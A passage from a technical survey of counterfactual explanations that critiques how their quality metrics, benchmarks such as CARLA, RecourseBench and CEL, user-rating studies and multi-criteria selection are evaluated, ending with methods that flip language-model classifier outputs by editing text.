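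Plausibility has an even less standard definition. Ahmed and colleagues use the formula above with five neighbours and call it yNN. In *CARLA*, an earlier benchmark, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) use the same name for the share of the five nearest neighbours that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual, so higher is better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), which compares such measures with human ratings, also averages the distance to five neighbours, but it adds up the differences in each feature instead of using straight-line distance.

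### Distances depend on the units

The loan applicant with a score of −2.5 is 2.20 units from the decision boundary when the lender measures income in tens of thousands of dollars. If the lender measures it in thousands, the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the distance becomes 2.45, but the applicant's score and chance of repaying stay the same.

The closest flip point moves too. In the first case, it has $9,690 more income and 1.9 fewer late payments than the applicant. In the second, it has only $120 more income but 2.4 fewer late payments, which is more than the applicant has. Both points also add a few months of credit history. The second point changes income much less only because a $10,000 raise now counts as ten units instead of one.

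Units can even decide which of two models seems easier to satisfy. The lender's alternative model B, from the earlier section on equally good models, also gives this applicant a score of −2.5:

| Income measured in | Distance, model A | Distance, model B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000s | 2.45 | **1.61** |
| $10,000s | 2.20 | **1.60** |
| $100,000s | **0.49** | 0.99 |

Researchers usually avoid this problem by rescaling each feature, for example by dividing it by its standard deviation, its median absolute deviation or the range between its lowest and highest values. It then makes no difference whether the original data were in dollars or thousands of dollars. The percentile costs used by Ustun and colleagues don't depend on the units either.

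But rescaling replaces an arbitrary unit with one that depends on the dataset. A raise of $10,000 is half a standard deviation in a town where incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000, but a quarter of one in a town where the standard deviation is $40,000. Dividing by the range is especially sensitive to outliers. If incomes run from zero to $200,000, the raise counts as 0.05, but adding one person who earns $1 million reduces it to 0.01.

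Costs measured in percentiles can't be compared directly either. In Ustun and colleagues' first two experiments, the median cost was a percentile shift of 0.20 for credit card customers and 0.14 for young adults. The young adults did not necessarily have easier recourse, because the percentiles come from different populations and describe different features. Moving up 14 percentiles in one population may take more work than moving up 20 in the other.

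*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) gives a hypothetical example of two lenders. In one lender's data, $5,000 of income is equivalent to an extra year in a job, while in a competitor's data the figure is $10,000. The lenders might give the same applicant different advice only because their data are spread differently. The paper suggests setting the scale from outside the data instead, for example by the money, time or effort that a change takes. It also notes that these differ between people, so a single exchange rate would still be wrong for many of them.

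Categorical features also make distances hard to compare. Many methods turn a feature such as occupation into yes-or-no columns, one for each job. Changing jobs then switches one column off and another on, which counts as two changes and a straight-line distance of 1.41. If researchers scale income from 0 to 1, going from the lowest income in the data to the highest counts as a distance of only 1.

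IM1, a measure used for image counterfactuals, has a similar problem. It compares how well two neural networks, both trained to reconstruct images, reconstruct the counterfactual. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) found in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* that IM1 scores were not comparable when researchers normalised the pixel values differently. Each team may also train its own networks, which is another reason not to compare scores between papers.

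### Averages that leave out the failures

The distance to a change that doesn't work means little, so researchers often average only over successes. This rewards methods that fail on difficult cases. Suppose a model refuses 100 people, of whom 80 are easy to help and 20 are hard. Method A flips the output for all of them, at a cost of 1 for each easy case and 6 for each hard one. Method B flips only the easy cases, at a cost of 1.2 each:

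| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flipped (of 100) | **100** | 80 |
| Average cost of successful changes | 2.0 | **1.2** |
| Average cost for the 80 people both can help | **1.0** | 1.2 |

B has the better average, but it is worse for every person it can help and useless for the rest.

Comparing costs only for people whom both methods can help removes the distortion, but it ignores the other 20 people, whom only A can help. Another option is to assign a cost to each failure. B's average cost exceeds A's if the cost per failure is above 5.2, but someone has to choose the cost per failure.

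A better option is to report how many people each method can help within a given budget. With a budget of 1, A helps 80 people and B helps none. With a budget of 1.2, both help 80, and with a budget of 6, A helps all 100 and B still helps 80. B never helps more people than A, and the comparison doesn't require assigning a cost to cases where a method fails. Ustun and colleagues point out that their maximum percentile shift makes this easy, because one audit with loose limits gives everyone's lowest cost, and researchers can then count how many people fall under any stricter limit.

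The problem also occurs in real benchmarks. In RecourseBench's test with the COMPAS rearrest data and a linear model, the Gravitational method had the smallest average distance, 0.119, but flipped only 5 of 50 outputs. The method of Wachter and colleagues flipped all 50 at an average distance of 0.162. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test with four random samples of people, Gravitational's average rose to 0.294, so a ranking by the original average would have put it first because of a few cases that happened to have small distances.

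The benchmark seems to average only over successful flips, although its formulas don't mention this. Another method flipped 29 of 50 outputs and changed 1.034 features on average, which matches 30 divided by 29 but no whole number divided by 50.

Missing cases also distort comparisons between models. On the same data, the average distance for Wachter and colleagues' method fell from 0.162 with the linear model to 0.070 with a neural network. A smaller distance suggests easier recourse, but the network's average leaves out the 26% of refused people for whom the method failed. Eight other methods flipped every output on both models. The average distance was larger with the network for five of them and smaller for three, so these results don't show which model offers easier recourse.

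### Different people and different rules

Even a perfect method can give misleading averages if two models refuse different people. Suppose four applicants have scores of −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −3, and the lender approves anyone at zero or above. All four are refused, by an average of 0.9 points. If the lender lowers its threshold by half a point, three applicants are approved and the fourth is 2.5 points short instead of 3. Everyone is better off, but the average shortfall among refused applicants has risen from 0.9 to 2.5. If approved applicants are counted as zero, the average falls from 0.9 to about 0.6, as it should.

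Setting both models to approve the same share of people helps, but they may still refuse different people. Models A and B each approve two of the lender's four past customers, but only one customer is refused by both. The problem is smaller when approval is rare. In Ustun and colleagues' experiment on young adults, both models approved 10%. Each therefore refused 90 of every 100 people, and at least 80 of every 100 were refused by both. If each had approved 50%, they might have refused entirely different people.

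The rules about which features can change matter just as much. In the Adult census data, CARLA treats age, sex and race as immutable, while RecourseBench lists only age and sex. On its housing data, RecourseBench allows every feature to change. A method usually finds smaller changes when it can alter more features, even if it searches no better.

Methods in the same benchmark can also follow different rules. In RecourseBench's test with credit data and a linear model, four methods changed all 20 of the model's inputs for every person. The benchmark's description implies that these inputs include sex and age group, which should have been immutable. If so, the four methods were solving an easier problem than the methods that followed the rules.

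A fair comparison of two models would therefore need these steps:

1. Take one sample of people whom neither model saw in training.
2. Set the thresholds so that both models approve the same share of them.
3. Give both models the same action set, and check that no proposal breaks it.
4. Measure every change on one scale, calculated from one population.
5. Record for each person whether they already had approval, what the cheapest change costs, or that the search found none.
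6. Compare costs separately for the people whom both models refuse.

Comparing two methods is simpler, because researchers can use both to explain the same model's refusals of the same people. They can't hold the people constant across datasets. They can still check whether one method beats another on each dataset, but they can't meaningfully compare the distances from different datasets.

### From CARLA to CEL

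In 2021 Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced CARLA, an early attempt at a common test. They ran 11 methods on three datasets, using a neural network and a logistic regression for each. They measured success rates, running times and the size of the recommended changes, and counted changes to immutable features and changes that weren't needed to flip the output. Among methods that treat features as independent, none did best on every measure.

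One of the 11 was Ustun and colleagues' integer program. It was among the best at changing few features, but its scores for this cover only the people for whom it succeeded. On the census data, it succeeded for only 52% of the people refused by the logistic regression and 28% of those refused by the neural network, which it could handle only through a linear approximation. On Give Me Some Credit, the figures were 39% and 7%.

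For the logistic regression, those failures may only mean that the integer program's action set contained no solution. A method based on random search flipped every output of the same model on the census data, with an average of only 0.10 changes to immutable features per person, so at least 90% of the refused people could flip the output without changing those features. CARLA gave all the methods the same data and models, but the integer program probably had a narrower action set, since it can also restrict the direction and size of each change.

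*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026), the newest large benchmark, covers 14 methods and 18 datasets. The model predicts a class in 13 of the datasets and a number in the other five. The researchers split each dataset into five parts, train the models on four of them and generate counterfactuals for cases in the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They scale numerical features to run from 0 to 1. They use each classification method to explain both a logistic regression and a small neural network.

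CEL measures plausibility with a normalizing flow, the type of neural network that Kostrzewa and colleagues used to estimate how common a combination of features is. The flow learns a separate pattern for each class, using the model's predictions as labels. A counterfactual scores well if it is typical of cases that already get the desired output.

Ten of the methods explain individual cases, and most of those in the classification results had perfect validity. They differed more in the changes they proposed. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, DiCE changed the fewest features, and PPCEF and CCHVAE produced some of the most typical cases. CCHVAE was the fastest of the methods compared, at 11.7 seconds on average, while CEGP took 474 seconds. Furman and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. CARLA found the same for its independent methods five years earlier.

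The other four methods look for changes that work for many people at once. AReS, which seeks one fixed change for everyone, had a validity of only 17% on the census data. Furman and colleagues write that AReS finds closer counterfactuals "when successful", and that T-CREx, a method for groups, finds closer and more plausible ones but with very low success rates. Method B looked better than method A in the same circumstances, so neither result shows that AReS or T-CREx finds smaller changes for the same people.

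CEL controls much more than separate papers do, but some gaps remain:

- The reported results average over the logistic regression and the neural network. A method that always works on one and never on the other would get 50%, which describes neither.
- Each model has its own refused people, and the protocol does not equalise approval rates. This is fair to the methods but doesn't allow a comparison of the models.
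- The abstract lists coverage among the measures, but the charts of results don't include it.
- The benchmark does not test whether changes still work after retraining, which the authors leave to future research.

The plausibility score may also favour PPCEF, because PPCEF searches for typical cases with a normalizing flow and CEL also scores them with one. Two of CEL's authors also helped to develop PPCEF. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a method has an advantage when it is scored on the same quality it was designed to achieve. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the reverse problem, in which methods built on another idea of similarity are bound to score poorly on standard distances.

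Terms and dataset names are also inconsistent. The CEL paper praises DiCE for having the "lowest sparsity" and GLANCE, another group method, for having higher sparsity, but both times it means that the method changes few features. CARLA's version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset has 150,000 people, 93% of them without financial distress, while CEL's has 16,714, split evenly between the two outcomes. RecourseBench names the Give Me Some Credit competition as the source of its credit data but lists a feature for sex, which was not among the features that Ustun and colleagues described, so it may be using a different dataset.

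### Do the rankings hold?

If distances can't be compared across datasets, rankings might still be. RecourseBench prints enough detail to check this. With linear models, 13 methods flipped every output on all four of its main datasets, so missing cases can't affect their averages. This is where five of them ranked by straight-line distance, with 1 for the smallest:

| Method | Rearrest (7 inputs) | Credit (20 inputs) | Housing (21 inputs) | Census (51 inputs) |
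|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGS | 1 (tied) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| ProPlace | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| PROBE | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| ROAR | 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Growing Spheres | 10 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

Growing Spheres was consistently poor, but the order of the others depended heavily on the dataset. Part of the explanation may be that straight-line distance can stay small when many inputs each change slightly. CoGS usually altered one or two features, while ROAR altered every input, so an applicant would probably prefer CoGS's advice. But with 51 inputs, ROAR could spread its changes thinly and get a shorter distance, 0.239 compared with 0.437 for CoGS.

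Rankings also depend on which methods a comparison includes. DiCE changed the fewest features in CEL, which does not include CoGS. In RecourseBench's credit test with a linear model, DiCE changed 7.2 features on average, while CoGS changed exactly one.

Changing the model can matter more than changing the data. On the rearrest data, the method LARR flipped every output of the linear model and none of the neural network's. Ahmed and colleagues also highlight CFVAE, whose success rate fell from 100% to 38%. But when they repeated the test with four random samples of people, CFVAE flipped 77% of the network's outputs, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. DiCE's average distance for the linear model was 0.348 in the main results and 1.245 in the repeats. The researchers describe the variation as minor, which is true among the four samples. But the gaps between the repeats and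 the main results are too large to be chance, so some other setting must have changed.

A study of recommender systems shows the same dependence on data. A counterfactual for these systems removes some of a user's past interactions, such as purchases or ratings, so that an item drops out of the user's recommendations. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 explanation methods because earlier studies had used different data, models and measures. GREASE, a method designed for recommenders that learn from a network of users and items, did well on Amazon fashion data but was the least effective at removing single items on larger datasets of film ratings and Yahoo users.

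Removal counts are not comparable across datasets in that study either. The average Amazon user had about 5 recorded interactions, while the average user in the film dataset had 95. Removing five interactions would erase most people's history in the Amazon dataset but hardly affect it in the film dataset.

With enough datasets, researchers can test whether a ranking is due to chance. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight methods on 140 datasets, using critical distance plots to show each method's average rank and how far apart two ranks must be to differ significantly. The paper's own method, DANCE, ranked first for plausibility by a significant margin. This is much stronger evidence than a win on three or four datasets, and it doesn't require distances to be comparable across datasets. But average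 ranks don't show the size of each win, and the method that is best on average can still be a poor choice for a particular lender.

Copying results from earlier papers adds one more source of error. Ahmed and colleagues report how many published figures they could reproduce to within 15% for 15 of their 27 methods. Their counts add up to 517 of 725, or 71%. They matched all 32 figures for CFVAE but only 36 of 72 for ROAR. If a new paper compares its results with a rival's published figures instead of rerunning the rival's method, part of any improvement may come from differences in software, settings or data.

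## Do explanation methods and quality metrics agree with each other and with users?

No method did best on every measure in the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, so anyone who wants to explain a decision has to choose one. Methods also often change different features for the same person and model. A lender that gives only one explanation can therefore decide which features an applicant hears about by choosing the method.

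### Ten methods and one widow

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, give an example from the Adult census data. A model predicted that a 26-year-old widow earned less than $50,000, and ten counterfactual methods looked for changes that would flip this prediction. One found nothing. These are some of the other results:

| Method | Who she would have to be |
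|---|---|
| NICE (two of its four versions) | herself, with a capital gain of $8,614 |
| DiCE | herself at 50, with a capital gain of $28,533 |
| WIT | a 29-year-old Black woman from Ecuador who has never married, with three other changes |
| SEDC | a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who has never married and whose role in the household is "wife" |
| CFproto | a 44-year-old self-employed man from Portugal with a doctorate, with five other changes |

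Each of these would flip the prediction, so each is true of the model. A company that wanted to keep sex and race out of its explanation could use DiCE or one of those two versions of NICE without telling her anything false. The table doesn't prove that the model relied on her sex, because SEDC and CFproto changed it together with several other features.

### How often a provider can hide or include a feature

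The researchers ran the same comparison on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and a neural network, picked 200 cases, and explained every case with the ten counterfactual methods and two methods of other kinds, SHAP and Anchors. SHAP scores how much each feature contributed to an output, and Anchors finds a rule that is enough to keep the output as it is. The comparison produced 192,000 explanations.

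Let $F$ be the set of all features and $E_1, \ldots, E_n$ the sets of features that appear in the $n$ explanations of one case. A feature appears in a counterfactual if the counterfactual changes it. The two main measures are

$$\text{exclusion} = \frac{|F \setminus (E_1 \cap \cdots \cap E_n)|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{span} = \frac{|E_1 \cup \cdots \cup E_n|}{|F|}$$

Exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and span is the share that at least one explanation includes. For the widow, CFproto changed ten of the 14 features and WIT changed seven, with five in common. With only these two methods, exclusion is 9/14, or 64%, and span is 12/14, or 86%. (The paper gives 57% for exclusion, which doesn't match its own formula.)

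Across all datasets, the ten counterfactual methods had an average exclusion of 99.6% for both random forests and neural networks. Span was 62% for random forests and 63% for neural networks. A provider who can choose among the ten methods can therefore nearly always leave a given feature out of the explanation, and can include it about three times in five.

The exclusion figure is less alarming than it sounds, because short explanations leave out most features anyway. The version of NICE that changes the fewest features changed about 15% of them on average, so on its own it left out about 85%. The measure also counts each feature separately. If one explanation changes only sex and another changes only race, exclusion is 100%, but neither explanation leaves out both.

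A third measure compares two methods directly by the percentage of features changed by one that the other leaves alone. For random forests, SEDC left alone 71% of the features that DiCE changed, although both are designed only to keep changes small or few. The figure was only 8% or 17% for two versions of NICE that share a search procedure, depending on which version's changes were used as the baseline.

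Span ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets, but it was hardly related to the number of features or the model's accuracy. The type of model made almost no difference to the amount of disagreement. The six methods that look for realistic cases had a combined span of nearly 60%, compared with about 36% for the four that only look for small changes. Methods in the first group usually change more features (one of them, GeCo, changed 74% on average). That group also has two more methods, and adding a method can only increase the span.

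### Is disagreement a fault?

Two methods that give different counterfactuals do not contradict each other. The loan applicant from the earlier sections can get approved by earning $100,000 or by clearing both late payments and earning $60,000. A flip set is designed to list both options.

If two methods each return a change reported as the smallest possible under the same distance and rules, but the changes differ in size, at least one method has missed the smallest change. Agreement does not prove quality, since two methods can agree just because they search in the same way.

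Whether disagreement does harm depends mostly on who chooses among the explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) also found that ten algorithms gave widely varying explanations for one credit applicant. It points out that this variety is useful to data scientists debugging their own company's model, because they want to find every problem. But a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and the lender knows all the possible explanations while the applicant sees only one. If the applicant is told to earn more, does so and gets the loan, they have no reason to suspect that being a man would also have changed the decision.

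### Picking the explanation first and the criterion afterwards

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of selection. An explanation is cherry-picked if another counterfactual that the provider's models and methods produce for the same person ranks higher on the criterion the provider is supposed to follow.

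In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The lender has five counterfactuals to choose from, and these two matter most:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be male | **2** | 1.044 |
| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | **1.025** |

If the lender has committed to changing as few features as possible, it must show the applicant the explanation that mentions gender. Without that commitment, it could look at the candidate explanations first, choose one that leaves out gender, and then claim that it always picks the one with the shortest distance. This would not look suspicious, because distance is a reasonable criterion.

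The lender can also choose how to scale the distance. The figures above come from dividing each change by the range among the applicant and the five candidates. If the lender instead used a range of €0 to €200,000 for income and 18 to 78 for age, the counterfactual that changes gender would be very slightly closer.

An explanation can leave people uninformed without meeting this definition. If the lender declares in advance that it will list only actionable changes, its flip set is not cherry-picked, but the woman still doesn't learn that gender mattered.

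Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest provider. The provider ran DiCE ten times per person with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). It claimed to report the closest counterfactual but avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with all the code and seeds could rerun the procedure and see that some reported counterfactuals were not the closest. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes instead, there were no discrepancies for the first ten people, because many counterfactuals tied, but there were discrepancies for eight of the first 100.

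An auditor without the seeds might compare average quality scores. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE 100 times with all features free to change and 100 times with the sensitive ones blocked, using the same 500 people each time. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the blocked version changed fewer features on average. Blocking therefore tended to have a detectable effect across many runs, but an auditor with only one run could not rely on it.

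An auditor who sees only the explanations can prove very little. One exception is when the stated type of model could not have produced all the explanations. For example, if a lender claims to use a linear model of income and gender, but its explanations advise women to earn more and men to earn less, the claim is false.

An audit can rerun the declared procedure and confirm that it produces the reported explanation, but even a perfect audit cannot show that the provider never tried other procedures and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to fix seeds and computing budgets by policy, and regulators to agree on standard procedures for each industry. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh proposed a similar measure, advance registration, to counter explanation hacking.

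Brughmans and colleagues consider two other remedies. Showing people every explanation would take the choice away from the lender, but it could overwhelm them and reveal too much of the model. Merging the explanations into one might only replace the disagreement with one between merging methods. They prefer that lenders document how they arrived at an explanation and submit that record to a third party. I expect this would work better if lenders had to submit the record before giving explanations, since the lender in the example above could justify either choice afterwards.

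### Do good scores mean good ratings?

Regulators could narrow the choice by requiring whichever explanation scores best on the usual quality metrics. This would make sense only if the metrics reflect something that matters to the people who receive the explanations. In March 2026, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reported a test of whether they do, with 167 participants.

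The researchers generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They selected 85 with varied metric scores. Each participant rated 12 of them, and each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings. The researchers asked participants whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They also averaged the five answers into one quality score.

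They compared the ratings with seven metrics, including the number and size of the changes and the distance to real cases. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric, the trust score, correlated significantly with the quality score. The trust score measures how much closer the altered case is to cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1.

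The separate datasets gave conflicting results:

| Data | Counterfactuals | Notable correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | −0.38 to −0.64, for metrics including number of changes, size of changes and diversity |
| Obesity | 30 | 0.37 to 0.52, for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | none significant |

Diversity is high when the changed features are unrelated to each other, and completeness is high when the changes involve the features that mattered most to the model. Diversity correlated negatively with ratings of mushroom explanations and positively with ratings of obesity explanations, so a developer could not use it as a general guide.

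The paper concludes that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But its rating scale runs from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and it does not mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If the researchers did not reverse it, people's preferences were the opposite of what the paper reports. The correlations would be weak and inconsistent either way.

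Combining metrics did not solve the problem. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of prediction model. They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The average $R^2$ was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which did best overall. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best of the 127 combinations reached 0.33 with a random forest. That figure is probably too high, because the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations will be partly due to luck. Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse.

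The study had so few counterfactuals per dataset that it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Individual participants also agreed little with each other, which limits how strongly any metric could correlate with their average ratings. If half of the variation in those averages were noise, even a perfect metric would have a correlation of only 0.71. So the study is good evidence against using these metrics instead of asking people, but it can't rule out moderate correlations. It also used a single method to generate counterfactuals. Every counterfactual shown did flip the model's output, so the study provides no evidence against checking validity.

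### What a satisfied user knows

People's ratings are easier to predict from their other ratings. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) used data from 206 people who rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility (whether people thought they could act on the changes) and trust (whether they believed the changes would bring about the desired outcome). The other ratings alone still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction. More complex explanations were not necessarily less satisfying, although many methods try to change as few features as possible.

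Some of this is probably because the same person gave all the ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything. In the March 2026 study, a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings.

A lender can use people's satisfaction with an explanation to judge whether they will accept it and perhaps whether they will try to follow it. Satisfaction does not show that they understand the model or can tell when it is wrong. Domnich and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa's team in which counterfactuals increased people's satisfaction and trust but did not make them much better at predicting the model. In Wang and Yin's experiment, counterfactuals improved people's understanding without reliably increasing their trust. Upadhyay and colleagues also found, in career-counselling experiments, that people can prefer the explanation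 that helps them less.

The March 2026 study also gives no sign that people could tell a better model from a worse one. Its mushroom model had an F1 score of 1.00 on test data, while its heart disease model scored 0.85. Yet when participants rated whether the predictions were accurate, the averages were almost the same, at 2.22 and 2.25 on the four-point scale. This comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report how many of the predictions participants saw were right.

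### Choosing by several criteria at once

In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (August 2026), Stefanowski argues that counterfactuals have no clear standard of quality beyond validity. Developers design each method to do well on particular measures, and some of those measures conflict. For example, the smallest change usually ends next to the decision boundary, while the most typical approved cases are usually far from it. Stefanowski proposes collecting candidates from several methods and choosing among them with multi-criteria decision analysis.

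The loan applicant shows how this works. Suppose the lender has five candidates, all of which lead to approval. The cost is the total log-percentile shift, with an income of $70,000 at the 68th percentile. The other column is a made-up distance to real customers, where a lower number means a more plausible result:

| Option | Cost | Distance to real customers |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments, $60,000 | **0.63** | 0.40 |
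| No late payments, $70,000 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| No late payments, $80,000 | 1.10 | **0.10** |
| One late payment, $80,000 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Two late payments, $100,000 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

No option is best on both, but the last two are worse on both than the $60,000 option, so the method discards them. The remaining three form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on both.

To choose among these three, the method defines an ideal point that has the best value in each column, here a cost of 0.63 and a distance of 0.10. No option reaches that point, so the method picks the closest one. If each column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the three options, the $70,000 option is 0.57 from the ideal point and the other two are each 1.00 away. The applicant would hear that they need an income of $70,000 and no late payments.

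The scaling acts as a preference, although Stefanowski describes this method as needing no information about the user's preferences. Scaling each column from 0 to 1 across all five options instead makes the $60,000 option closest to the ideal point, at a distance of 0.38 compared with 0.41 for the $70,000 option. Including the two options that nobody should want therefore changes the result, and a lender could exploit this as easily as any other choice of scale.

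Discarding options can also hurt applicants. Someone who can clear only one late payment never learns that $80,000 would be enough, as with the flip set computed earlier.

*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) reports the experiments behind the proposal. They combined nine methods and used three criteria: the size of the change, the distance to real cases, and the share of nearby cases that the model puts in the desired class. For one 24-year-old in the Adult data, the nine methods produced 82 candidates. Five didn't flip the output and 18 changed race, sex or native country. Of the other 59, only 13 were on the Pareto front. The selected candidate changed only capital gains, from zero to $17,327. That may be a good compromise between the three metrics, but it is not much use to someone who works 30 hours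 a week and has no investments to sell.

On the Adult data as a whole, the averages were:

| Method | Size of change | Distance to real cases | Nearby cases in desired class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADEX | **0.20** | 0.30 | 17% |
| DiCE | 1.03 | 0.77 | 37% |
| Multi-criteria choice | 1.02 | **0.17** | **94%** |

The multi-criteria choice was much more plausible than DiCE's counterfactuals for about the same size of change, but it required changes five times as large as CADEX's. It had the best average rank on all four datasets in the study and, like DiCE, found an actionable counterfactual for everyone. Some of this advantage comes from being able to draw on nine methods and discard their failures before scoring.

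Stępka and colleagues also simulated users who weigh the three criteria differently. On the Adult data, their approach gave the best result for about 85% of the possible preferences, losing mainly when a user cared almost exclusively about one criterion. No real people took part, and the 2024 paper left the question of whether the approach matches how people choose to later research. Stefanowski now writes that it "aligns with the human perspective", but reports no experiment on this. The March 2026 ratings give reason to doubt it, since a compromise between metrics can only be as useful to people as the metrics themselves.

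## Can flips show how far to trust a language model's output?

A loan application has a fixed list of features, and a lender can say which ones the applicant can change, but text has no such list. Someone who wants to flip a model's output about a film review can replace, delete or add any words, and rewriting enough of the review will almost always flip the output. A flip is therefore informative only if we also know how small the edit is and what it does to the meaning.

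### One review and two edits

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give this review as an example: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." A language model labels it negative. It labels both of these rewrites positive:

| Rewrite | Edits | Share of the original 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." | 7 | 64% |
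| "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience." | 3 | 27% |

The edit count is the fewest words someone must replace, delete or insert to turn the original into the rewrite. The three-word edit replaces "dull", "predictable" and "failed".

Counting edited words is a crude way to measure a change in meaning. Inserting "never" before "dull" reverses part of the criticism, but it counts as one edit, the same as replacing "movie" with "film", which changes nothing important. Researchers therefore often also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

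Both rewrites are positive reviews, so a careful reader would change their answer too. These flips are therefore no reason to doubt the original output. A flip caused by a typing error would be a reason to doubt it, because a typing error is unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film.

### How a search finds a small edit

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) describes MiCE, an early method that trains the language model T5 to edit text. The researchers blank out the words that most affect a classifier's output, and T5 learns to fill the gaps to suit a given label. To flip the classifier's output for a new review, they blank out part of the review and give T5 the opposite label.

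As with constrained flip points, the search repeatedly halves a range, here 0% to 55%, to find how much of the text to blank out. T5 writes 15 versions at each level. If none flips the label, the search keeps the three most promising and edits those, for up to three rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers built from RoBERTa-large, another language model of the time:

| Task | Outputs flipped | Average edit, as a share of the words |
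|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 17% |
| Topics of online posts (Newsgroups) | 99% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions (RACE) | 92% | 33% |

A 17% edit changes about 40 words in a 230-word review, which is a lot for a "minimal" edit. The size also depends on the editor. When the researchers trained T5 with randomly chosen blanks, the average edit to a film review grew to 26% with the same classifier. As with flip points, a search can only give an upper limit on the smallest change.

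Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, use a general language model as the editor and let it try repeatedly:

1. The language model rewrites the text to get a chosen label.
2. The classifier labels the rewrite. If it gives the chosen label, the rewrite is valid and the loop stops.
3. If not, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

They compare three kinds of feedback: the classifier's confidence score, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, and a written critique that the language model produces of its own rewrite. The table shows the percentage of labels flipped by FIZLE, an earlier method that asks only once, and then by iFlip with written critiques:

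| Language model | Film reviews (IMDb) | News topics (AG News) | Sentence pairs (SNLI), editing the first | Sentence pairs (SNLI), editing the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5 → 98.4 | 30.8 → 73.5 | 30.5 → 63.8 | 40.4 → 77.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4 → 98.0 | 16.4 → 73.2 | 45.4 → 59.6 | 52.4 → 75.4 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 92.4 → 99.6 | 41.6 → 90.0 | 40.2 → 56.6 | 53.4 → 68.0 |

(In SNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.)

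Across all settings, iFlip's flip rate was 57.8% higher than the average of five earlier methods, but its rewrites were 8.3% less similar to the originals. Flip rate counts any change of label, so on AG News, which has four topics, a rewrite could count as a flip without reaching the chosen topic.

Much of the improvement seems to come from trying again. With no feedback, OLMo2-7B flipped 74.2% of the news labels, slightly more than with written critiques. When the feedback was a list of random words presented as important, the model flipped 79.4%. Feedback made more difference when the model edited the first sentence of a pair, but there too it flipped more labels with random words (67.2%) than with written critiques.

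The classifier in these tests was BERT, so the results show how well large language models can flip a much smaller model's output, not what would flip a large model's own answers. iFlip stops at the first rewrite that works, even if a shorter edit exists. Three people rated its rewrites of ten news articles at 5.1 out of 6 for satisfaction and FIZLE's at 2.9, but they did not judge whether the classifier's labels were right.

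### Asking a model what would change its answer

A chatbot user can skip the search and ask the chatbot what would have changed its answer. The reply, a self-generated counterfactual, amounts to a prediction of the model's own behaviour and can be wrong. To check it, someone has to give the model the changed input in a new conversation, because the earlier answer could influence the new one. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) measures validity with and without the original conversation.

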